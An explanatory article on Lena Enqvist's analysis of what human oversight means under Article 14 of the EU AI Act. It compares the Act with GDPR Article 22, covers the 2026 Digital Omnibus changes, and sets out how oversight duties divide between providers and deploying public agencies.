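# Lena Enqvist on what "human oversight" means and when it applies under the EU AI Act

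## What did Lena Enqvist analyse, and what is the law today?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of them in August 2028. Among the systems it permits, the Act sets the strictest rules for those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that helps an authority decide who qualifies for a public benefit. The Act calls these high-risk AI systems, and one of its requirements for them is human oversight. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use.

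The Act never defines human oversight, so its meaning is hard to pin down. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists dozens of defined terms, but oversight is not among them. If a municipality uses software to score applications for housing support, human oversight could mean that an official rereads every file before a decision goes out, or that a manager checks error rates once a month without opening any files. The two arrangements catch different mistakes, and the first costs far more. The word "effectively" does not settle which one is required. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether the oversight works. The municipality could pass a checklist and still do badly in a study.

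Lena Enqvist, a Swedish administrative lawyer, took up the problem in 2023, when the Act was still a draft.

### Enqvist's research and her three questions

Enqvist is an associate professor at the Department of Law at Umeå University in Sweden. According to the university's *Lena Enqvist* page, she specialises in administrative law, the law on how public authorities act and decide, and also works on social security, privacy and medical law. Her current research covers automation and AI in public services. In her lecture slides, *Between Legal and (Non) Responsible AI*, she explains that social security appeals to someone with these interests because authorities make very many decisions there, each of which matters a great deal to the person concerned. She also describes a general interest in how digitalisation may shift discretion and responsibility, and how it affects legality, equal treatment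 and people's ability to contest a decision.

In the same lecture, Enqvist distinguishes an AI system's predictions from legal decisions, which helps explain why an administrative lawyer would care about oversight. An AI system that learns from data takes facts about a person and produces a score or a classification, which is credible to the extent that the system's results match past outcomes. A legal decision has to connect the relevant facts to a rule and show why the result follows. Enqvist points out that an accurate prediction is therefore not the same as a justified decision, and that a system can comply with the law without producing lawful decisions. In the housing example, the software might be right about most applicants, but the municipality would still owe each of them a legal reason, and somebody would have to supply it.

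Much of this work belongs to a project called HYDE, short for "Human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decision-making systems". In a semi-automated system, software and a person both contribute to the decision. According to Umeå University's *HYDE* (2021) page, the project brought together law and informatics to study such systems in social welfare, law enforcement and online moderation. It aimed to clarify what the human users are responsible for and how working with the software affects their judgement and autonomy. A practical motive, according to the project description, was that courts had begun to review these systems and increasingly found them lacking in transparency, legality and proportionality. The Swedish Research Council funded HYDE, which started in 2021 and ended in 2024 or 2025 (the university's pages give different dates). The catalogue record of Enqvist's 2023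 article includes what looks like a grant number from the same council, so the article very probably came out of this project.

In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (*Law, Innovation and Technology*), Enqvist (2023) describes the draft AI Act's oversight rule as the first general and sharply worded requirement of its kind in European law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, but it concerns a particular type of decision and does not set out how to build or supervise an AI system.

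Enqvist asks three questions about the draft: what people must oversee, when they must do it, and who must do it. The housing example shows how much the answers can differ. People might oversee one applicant's score, or the software's behaviour across ten thousand applicants, where a pattern of discrimination would show up that no single file reveals. Oversight might start while engineers are still designing the software, or only once officials are using it. The person responsible might work for the company that sold the software or for the municipality that bought it. If a rule leaves these questions open, each party may assume that another has dealt with them.

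In her main conclusion, Enqvist criticises the draft for unclear passages and gaps, and warns of the consequences of trusting providers, broadly the companies that develop AI systems, too much to secure what she calls the "oversight infrastructure" of high-risk systems. Article 14 helps explain this concern, because it leaves the provider to identify the oversight measures, including those that the buyer will carry out. If the provider chooses badly, the official responsible for oversight may lack the means to carry it out.

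*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which examined the same proposal from an engineering perspective, read the draft more favourably. It judged that Article 14 had gathered the best elements of human involvement and expressed them fairly comprehensively, and it called the demand for effective oversight a strong and non-negotiable position. Enqvist also thinks the requirement is sharply worded, but her objection concerns who has to make it work, which strong wording does not settle.

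### What counts as high-risk, and who has duties

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, which Article 3 defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Act bans some practices outright. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but must meet a series of requirements, including human oversight. Below these are systems subject only to transparency duties, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

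An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law, when the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The second is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples, and the list also includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. Lawyers often call the Annex III systems "stand-alone" because they are not part of a regulated product.

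The list has an exception. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. The provider makes that assessment, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it in advance. This bears on Enqvist's concern about providers, because a provider may have a say in whether the oversight requirement applies to its product, as well as in how to meet it.

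The Act calls the two main parties the "provider" and the "deployer". The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, reproduces the definitions on its website. A provider is a person, company or public authority that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the simplest case, a software company is the provider and a municipality is the deployer. But both definitions expressly include public authorities, so a welfare agency that commissions its own system and runs it under its own name is both. For such an agency, asking whether the law trusts providers too much means asking how far the state may supervise itself.

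Article 14, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must build the necessary oversight measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer to put in place. They must also supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand it, question its output and stop it.

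### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted Act

Enqvist analysed the proposal that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published in April 2021, not the final text. The proposal introduced the risk-based approach, as Griesel and Matschak note in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated changes. The largest was a new chapter on general-purpose models. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, appeared in the Union's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, about a year after Enqvist's article.

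Much of the proposed Article 14 survived. Its opening paragraph, as *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* quotes it, matches the adopted one except for a few words at the end that do not change the meaning. Other changes are more substantive. The Act replaces "user" with "deployer". The proposal expected overseers to fully understand a system's capacities and limitations, while the Act expects them to properly understand the relevant ones, which is a more realistic but lower standard. The Act also adds a sentence tying the oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

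The 2023 article's criticism of the vague words in the opening paragraph applies to the present law as well as the draft. Its criticism of the reliance on providers needs to be rechecked, because Article 26 of the adopted Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, and the proposal contained no such duty.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The law changed again in 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. An omnibus, in EU usage, is a single law that amends several others, and this one amends the AI Act together with the rules on aviation and machinery. It did not amend Article 14. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages throughout the Act, but none in Article 14.

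The timetable did change. The high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the stand-alone systems of Annex III and a year later to systems in regulated products. They now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, confirms both dates. (It places the adoption of the Omnibus on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.)

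The official reason for the delay is that member states were late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules, and the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested and published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament timeline, the standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight and have to rely mainly on the Act's own wording.

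Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the delay only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Enqvist's concern is very different, but Raposo's description of the changes is fair for Article 14, because its unclear wording is the same and the parties just have longer to work out what it means. Nobody has a legal duty to comply with Article 14 until December 2027, so authorities cannot yet enforce it and courts have had no occasion to interpret the duty in practice.

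The Omnibus, the EU's amending regulation, does affect oversight indirectly. It allows the Commission to limit particular requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Omnibus also softens the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26 still separately requires competent overseers, but the general training behind that requirement has become less certain.

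The rules for older systems may matter most to the public authorities that Enqvist studies. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that is already on the market or in service when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Once one unit is exempt, later units of the same type and model are too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a bank's credit-scoring system has no such deadline. A benefits agency that starts using a new scoring system in November 2027, and does not change the design, can run it for more than two and a half years before it has to meet Article 14.

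## How does human oversight differ from a human in the loop and from GDPR Article 22?

The first of Enqvist's three questions is what people must oversee. In the housing example, the municipality could have to oversee the software's general behaviour, each score, or the final decision on each application. The Act contains only an indirect answer, which is easy to confuse with two older ideas: keeping a human in the loop, and Article 22 of the GDPR.

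### What people have to oversee

The opening paragraph of Article 14 makes the system itself the main object of oversight. Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, supports this reading. In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, people should be able to oversee how AI systems function, make sure users keep to the intended use, and deal with the systems' effects throughout their life.

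Article 14(4), which lists what overseers must be able to do, covers individual outputs as well. Some of the abilities concern the system's functioning, such as noticing malfunctions. Others can be exercised only in a particular case, such as interpreting an output correctly and disregarding, overriding or reversing it.

Article 14 mostly does not cover the final decision. Suppose the software scores an applicant correctly, but the official misreads the housing rules and rejects the application. The system has worked as it should, so the applicant has to seek a remedy under administrative law.

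Article 14 also does not generally require a person to review every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how high enforceable penalties can go if human oversight is to stay effective, likewise reads the article as requiring a person who is able to override the system but who does not have to be present. Article 14 makes one exception, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a station camera against a watchlist. At least two competent people must verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though the European Commission notes in its summary that this rule has exceptions for some law enforcement and border control uses. The requirement supports the general reading because the drafters evidently knew how to require a check on each result and did so for only one technology.

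This reading creates a practical problem, because an official can't override a score that nobody has looked at. If the municipality only studies monthly statistics, it may discover that the software underrates single parents, but some families will already have been rejected. To override scores in time, it would need to choose which ones to examine before decisions go out, perhaps by random sampling or by flagging unusual cases. Article 14 does not say how to choose them.

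### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the Commission had appointed. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, the group described three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
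- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene while engineers are designing the system, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human in command:** a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

In the municipality, an official who checks each score before it takes effect is in the loop. A manager who watches the error rates and can suspend the software is on the loop. The head of the housing department, who can decide that software should not score homeless applicants at all, is in command.

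Article 14 uses none of these terms, but its list of abilities includes elements of each, since overseers must be able to override an output, monitor the system and decide not to use it in a given situation. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal publication In Principle, says that the Act clearly calls for human oversight in its general aims but is less clear about the duties of particular parties. A provider cannot tell from Article 14 which loop model to build for, so the models don't remove that uncertainty.

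*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people can play while an AI system runs, takes a firmer position and treats human oversight as a form of being on the loop. In this account, an overseer can intervene but is not a necessary step in the normal decision process. This fits the wording of Article 14 well, but institutions may organise oversight differently. *Judges-in-the-loop* considers courts that give the oversight role to the judges who use a decision support system. These judges review each output and decide whether to follow it.

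The two accounts are compatible if one person can hold both roles. A judge who decides every case is a necessary step in each decision and may also have the power to correct the system. But a judge can decide cases well and still fail to oversee the system. A judge who sees forty outputs a month may not know that the software performs badly nationally, so someone with the national figures would have to notice.

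### How GDPR Article 22 works

The GDPR focuses on the person affected. Article 22 applies when there is a decision about someone, the decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Rejecting an application for housing support would have such effects.

Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it applies only when a person objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter on 7 December 2023 in C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen*. As Enqvist (2024) explains in *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, the court held that Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, so the person does not need to invoke the right.

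The ruling also broadened what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender often cannot explain the score and the agency would have no duty to. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

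A solely automated decision may be lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. Public authorities mostly have to rely on authorisation by law. Enqvist points out that the other two exceptions will rarely suit them, partly because people can hardly consent freely when a powerful authority asks them to.

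When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the Court said in C-634/21 that the safeguards in such a law must include them. The right to human intervention covers one person's case, and that person has to request it. A municipality could grant every request without examining how its software treats applicants as a group.

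Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 guidelines, the national data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, addressed organisations that add a person for appearance's sake. Drawing on this guidance, Enqvist notes that a decision may still count as solely automated if a system drafts it and a person regularly approves the draft. EDPS (2025), the supervisor for data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly distinguishes symbolic involvement from oversight by someone with the power and position to monitor a system in substance. It calls oversight effective when the oversight improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

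*Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that Article 22 is naturally read as demanding a human in the loop. On this view, a well-run on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better, since a human's presence is enough to satisfy Article 22. That is a fair criticism of Article 22's wording, but less so of the law in practice, because both the 2017 guidance and the SCHUFA ruling take into account what the person contributes as well as whether one is present.

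### The two laws compared

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A high-risk AI system, whether it decides or only assists |
| **Object** | The decision about one person | The system in use, including its outputs |
| **Addressee** | The controller, who determines why and how to process the data | The provider; Article 26 adds duties for the deployer |
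| **Affected person's rights** | To obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | None in Article 14 itself |

An applicant cannot use Article 14 of the AI Act to demand that an official look at her file. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but not a right to have a person reconsider those decisions.

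Because the tests differ, passing one does not mean passing the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) accepts that the two laws have a similar aim, that nobody should face an automated decision without the possibility of human intervention. But it argues that after SCHUFA an organisation can comply with the Act's oversight rules and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22. This seems right. The municipality might appoint a trained official, warn her about relying too much on the software and give her a working override button. If she then accepts nearly every score within seconds, the municipality may have the formal arrangements the Act requires while the software effectively makes the decisions.

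Conversely, careful review of each application would take the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act if no reviewer could detect a malfunction or stop the system.

### Has Article 22 changed?

The AI Act's high-risk rules have new dates, but Article 22 has applied since 2018 with its wording unchanged. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in a separate data law package, also called the Digital Omnibus. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, asked for clearer wording on automated decisions. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court had clarified it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

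The member states moved in that direction with a compromise text in April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the text keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It also clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders and insurers more than welfare authorities, which rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

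The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but none of the package is law yet, as Rijo (2026) stresses in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that position in February.

### Enqvist's two systems

In her 2024 paper, Enqvist applies both laws to two types of software that social security authorities use. The first type follows fixed rules that people wrote and makes decisions by itself. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses such a system for parental benefits. It checks each condition for the benefit against a defined set of evidence and sends the claimant a decision. The agency handles about 65 to 71 percent of these cases fully automatically.

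Article 22 plainly applies here, so Sweden needs a law that authorises the decisions. Its Administrative Procedures Act contains only a very broad permission for authorities to decide automatically. The Swedish legislator considered the general procedural safeguards, which are the same for manual cases, to be sufficient. Enqvist doubts that a general permission is enough on its own. She reads C-634/21 as requiring the law to be precise enough for someone to tell what data processing it allows and which safeguards apply. But several laws can supply that precision together, and they need not mention the GDPR. The detailed rules on who qualifies for a benefit may therefore help to provide the missing precision.

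The AI Act, on the other hand, probably does not apply to this system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and software that only executes human-written rules does not do this. Enqvist treats this exclusion as likely rather than certain because it depends on how a particular system is built. If she is right, Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to oversee software that decides most parental benefit cases in Sweden.

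Her second type of system uses machine learning to assist an official. The same agency uses one called SAMU to analyse the language of medical certificates. It directs administrators to passages that matter for judging whether a claimant can work, and that judgment determines whether the person gets sickness or activity compensation. Enqvist thinks Article 22 is unlikely to apply, because the administrator still has to weigh the information and the software's link to the final decision is too indirect.

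SAMU counts as AI, but Enqvist is unsure whether its work is close enough to assessing eligibility for benefits to make it high-risk. She compares it with Insight, an American system that flags possible quality problems in draft decisions on benefits. SAMU is closer to assessing eligibility than Insight, which may be too far from it to be high-risk. For the rest of her analysis, she assumes that systems like SAMU are generally high-risk.

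She worked from the February 2024 text of the Act, but the adopted version does not remove the doubt. A system can qualify for the exception in Article 6(3) if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment, and highlighting passages for an official to read looks like preparation. However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk under Annex III, and SAMU arguably does this when it picks out facts about a claimant's health and capacity to work.

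The odd result is that Article 14 probably doesn't cover the system that decides without an official but may cover the one that helps an official read. Enqvist acknowledges that rule-based systems are easier to inspect, and their risks are generally lower, which partly explains the difference. But she also warns that fixed rules can be too rigid for cases that call for judgment, and her introduction cites a serious failure of simple automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes and automatically sent out debt notices, about 433,000 of them faulty. Income averaging is a fixed calculation, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act's oversight requirement.

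Even so, Enqvist values that the AI Act applies to both full and partial automation. In her view, the practical difference between the two depends on how an agency organises its work as well as on the technology. If staff let a support tool's output replace their own assessment, the tool can strongly influence who receives a benefit even though an official formally decides. With SAMU, this could happen if busy administrators started reading only the highlighted passages. They would then overlook any fact the software missed, and the file would still show a human decision. For the same reason, she warns against a narrow reading of Annex III that considers only the tool's direct technical role in the decision and ignores its overall effect.

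### Koulu's criticism of "human versus machine"

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, questions the assumption behind all of these rules that human control is a safeguard. In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) studied three EU policy documents on AI, including the Expert Group's guidelines, to identify the problems that human control is implicitly assumed to solve. She argues that the documents leave out earlier research on how people work with automated systems, which had already shown the limits of human control. As a result, in her view, they treat human and machine as opposites, with the human as the safeguard. She calls this dichotomy harmful and the focus on human control "insufficient and misguided".

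Her criticism fits Article 22 better than Article 14. A prohibition that depends on the word "solely" leads people to sort decisions into human and machine ones, although the guidance and the SCHUFA ruling have made that division less strict. Article 14, which came later, covers systems in which people and software work together, and it expressly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it still relies on a person to correct the system's failures, and the research Koulu cites gives reason to doubt that people do this reliably.

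A year before the Commission proposed Article 14, Koulu also warned that once human oversight became part of legal procedure, it would be harder to ask whether it works. She does not conclude that people are unnecessary, because she connects human agency with the legitimacy of legal decisions. A claimant may want an official to consider her case even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the official would, but Article 14 gives her no right to that.

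## Does oversight happen at design time or during use, and who is responsible?

Enqvist's second question is when people must oversee an AI system, and her third is who must do it. The questions are linked because the AI Act gives different tasks to different parties at different times. Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool from a software company to estimate whether applicants qualify for disability benefit. The company's decisions while developing the tool partly determine what the agency's officials can later notice or correct.

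### Design first, oversight later

Under the first paragraph of Article 14, as the European Commission reproduces it, providers must ensure that high-risk systems are "designed and developed" so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The duty therefore applies at design time, although the oversight happens during use. The software company can break Article 14 before the agency processes any applications, by selling a tool whose estimates nobody can interpret. If the tool is easy to oversee but the officials never oversee it, the company has probably still met paragraph 1, which requires only that people can oversee the system.

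Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier would expect more of the company. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they argue that the word "effectively" sets the legal standard. They think the requirement loses its meaning if a provider warns officials about relying too much on the software but never assesses whether the warning works.

Griesel and Matschak, who compared the drafts up to the provisional agreement of early 2024, also place much of the work of oversight at the design stage. Paragraph 1 mentions only the period of use, but most oversight measures are technical or organisational and need preparation. In their view, the provider's duty also covers any further development of the system, since an update could otherwise undo the user's ability to oversee it. Oversight ends when somebody stops the system, and the task is then to find the error in the records.

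Article 14 is much vaguer about when a person has to check the system during use. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had described a person validating each output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards, or monitoring the system live and intervening. Griesel and Matschak point out that the later drafts left open whether oversight has to happen in real time. They see a missed chance to set rules on frequency for particular sectors. The agency could plausibly check refusals before they go out or sample them three months later, and the difference would matter to an applicant with no other income.

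### Two routes, and the provider chooses on both

Under Article 14(3), a provider can supply oversight measures in either or both of two ways. It can build them into the system before sale, when that is technically feasible. For example, the disability tool might show which facts lowered an applicant's estimate, or produce no estimate when the medical file is incomplete. The provider can also identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out. It might tell the agency to have a second official review every refusal, or to compare results for different age groups each month.

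Under the second route, the agency carries out the oversight measures, but the company decides before sale what they are. The measures have to fit the context of use, which the company must predict. Article 14(3) does not require the company to consult the agency, which may not be a customer yet. The agency can add its own checks, but these are limited to the information the tool provides.

### What a provider cannot know

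Given this dependence, Enqvist warns against trusting providers too much. Part of the problem is Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and to the presumable context of use. Griesel and Matschak, citing Enqvist's 2023 article, consider this duty fairly easy to meet, because a reasonable assessment apparently suffices and the provider does not have to investigate. For example, a provider could base its assessment on assumptions about a typical caseworker and office without visiting an office.

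The company lacks some of the information it would need. It may know that the agency employs trained caseworkers, but not that half of them started last spring. It may recommend a careful review of every refusal without knowing that each official has ten minutes per file, or that applications double in January. If it sells the same tool to thirty agencies, one set of instructions has to work in all of them.

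The agency's legal duties are even harder to anticipate, because much administrative and benefits law is national. Laux and Ruschemeier use a recruitment example to show how a provider and a deployer can disagree about what counts as a correct result. A provider sets a fairness threshold for its hiring tool, under which a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. The tool then selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, although inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. The deployer may still consider the process fair. In Laux and Ruschemeier's view, the overseer is not bound by the provider's figure and has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

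Relying on providers is defensible because the company knows what data it used to train the tool and where its errors cluster, and only the company can easily change the interface. Griesel and Matschak accept that the Act gives responsibility to the two parties best placed to secure oversight, one technically and the other organisationally. This reasoning is persuasive for built-in controls, but less persuasive for the second route, where the company prescribes how an office it has never seen should organise its work.

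Enqvist's objection is therefore strongest where the provider has to guess, and the Act requires little checking of that guess before sale. The provider of a benefits tool carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, without any outside body taking part.

### From Article 29 to Article 26

The 2021 proposal would have required little of the agency. Under its Article 29, users would have had to follow the provider's instructions, ensure that input data they controlled was relevant, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if they saw a serious risk. On human oversight, the article only preserved their freedom to organise their own resources when carrying out the measures the provider indicated. The idea that overseers need competence, training and authority appeared in Recital 48, which explained the law but imposed no duty.

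The European Parliament's 2023 version went considerably further. According to Griesel and Matschak, it would have required deployers to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14, to the extent that they control a system. Deployers would also have had to ensure that overseers were qualified and had the resources to supervise the system effectively. The adopted text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, instead requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

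This partly answers Enqvist. The agency knows its staff and now has a binding duty to choose suitable overseers. "Authority" should rule out an overseer who needs a manager's permission to reject an estimate, and "support" can reasonably include time. But Article 26 does not set how many overseers an agency needs, a gap that Griesel and Matschak also noticed in the provisional agreement. Article 26(3) also keeps the old formula, under which the deployer is free to organise its resources but the measures it implements are those "indicated by the provider".

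Suppose the agency appoints its most experienced disability caseworker, trains her and lets her overrule any estimate. If the tool displays only a number, she still can't tell whether it reflects the applicant's condition or a badly scanned form. The agency has chosen a suitable overseer, but the company has probably breached Article 14 because its customer cannot interpret the output. The agency may discover this only after it has paid. Article 26 improves the choice of overseers but does not change the supply of tools that Enqvist describes.

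Laux and Ruschemeier also find a mismatch in who is responsible. Only providers have an explicit duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, yet the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation. Many of its causes are also found there, including workload, training, tiredness, accountability for results and the social environment at work. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute the focus on providers to the Act's roots in product safety law, which traditionally regulates the supplier.

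Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias insofar as they control its causes. The wording allows this. Otherwise, the company could add a pop-up warning, the agency could give each official eighty files a day, and both could say they had done their part. They also suggest that a provider might, to be safe, encourage overseers to correct too much rather than too little. The harm from wrong corrections would then fall on the deployer and the people it decides about.

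### One purchase from start to finish

If the disability tool is high-risk, the agency buys it ready-made under the company's name, and the agency does not alter it, the main duties are divided as follows.

| Stage | Software company (provider) | Benefits agency (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before sale** | Manage risks and data quality; write the technical documentation and instructions; build in or identify oversight measures; assess its own compliance; register the system | No oversight duty yet, but it can set conditions in the tender |
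| **At installation** | Supply the tool in a form that lets people oversee it, with instructions that describe the measures | Check the EU database and register its use; assess the effects on fundamental rights; appoint, train and support overseers |
| **In daily use** | Monitor the system's performance; correct faults; report serious incidents | Follow the instructions; check input data it controls; monitor operation; keep logs for at least six months; tell applicants about the system; suspend use and report if a risk appears |

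Some of the agency's duties can prevent it from using the tool. It must not use the tool if it finds that the tool is missing from the EU database. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must suspend the tool and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The agency's experience from its own cases then takes priority over the provider's plan, but the tool may already have affected many applicants by that time.

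The agency carries out the fundamental rights assessment before first use, so it would be a natural place to plan oversight around the agency's own staff and caseload. But Article 27 of the adopted Act requires the agency to describe how it will implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use", so the agency again starts from the provider's list.

The agency has most influence before it signs the contract, when the Act gives it no oversight duty. In *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, Enqvist notes that the Commission published model clauses for public purchases of AI in September 2023. An agency could use its contract to require the company to observe caseworkers before it decides on the oversight measures, or to secure later changes to the display. That would meet much of her objection, but only if the agency knows what to ask for and is an important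 enough customer to get it, which a small municipality buying a standard product may not be.

### Can an authority buy its way out?

Enqvist (2024) argues that public authorities could avoid most of the AI Act's requirements by buying systems instead of developing them, which could leave gaps in accountability and legitimacy. The Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and providers have far more of them. When an authority buys a system, the vendor has the provider's duties, so a private company is responsible for design choices that influence who receives public money. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an agency that decides how to use personal data is responsible for that use, whoever wrote the software.

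She also identifies limits to this strategy. An authority that hires a contractor to build a tailored system, then runs it under its own name, is still the provider. If the contractor's name stays on the tool, the authority can at least argue that it is only a deployer.

A deployer that buys a finished product can also become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen: rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. (Enqvist's paper discusses the same rules under their earlier number, Article 28.) An agency that bought a general tool for sorting letters and began using it to judge eligibility would become a provider in the third way. In the case of rebranding, the parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract, according to the text on activeMind.legal's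 *Article 25* page. An agency might therefore put its own logo on the disability tool and leave the provider's duties with the vendor.

Substantial modification will probably cause the most trouble. It means a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes that a self-learning system makes to itself do not count if the provider determined and assessed them in advance. Enqvist expects that a tool for benefits cases will often need adapting to the agency's tasks, so that many buyers could become providers. She says only that this closes the door "a bit", and her caution is justified because a vendor that plans for local settings in its original assessment can let each agency adjust the tool without becoming a provider.

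The rule can also discourage better oversight. The agency might dislike the bare number on the screen and have its own programmers add an explanation of each estimate. If that change is substantial, the agency takes on all the provider's duties for the system. The original company must still cooperate and share information, but it is no longer the provider. An agency with a limited budget might reasonably prefer to keep the poor display. It is hard to say at present whether such a change would count as substantial. The Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines in June on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

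### Which people inside the organisation?

Once it is clear that the agency is the deployer, Article 26 leaves it to choose who oversees the system, and the obvious candidate is whoever already uses the tool. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Isabella Banks examined that choice for courts, considering judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases in decisions made with AI support. Banks finds that overseeing a high-risk system is too big a task for judges alone, although their legal training and firm authority over their own decisions would seem to make them unusually good candidates. Banks proposes a different way of involving them.

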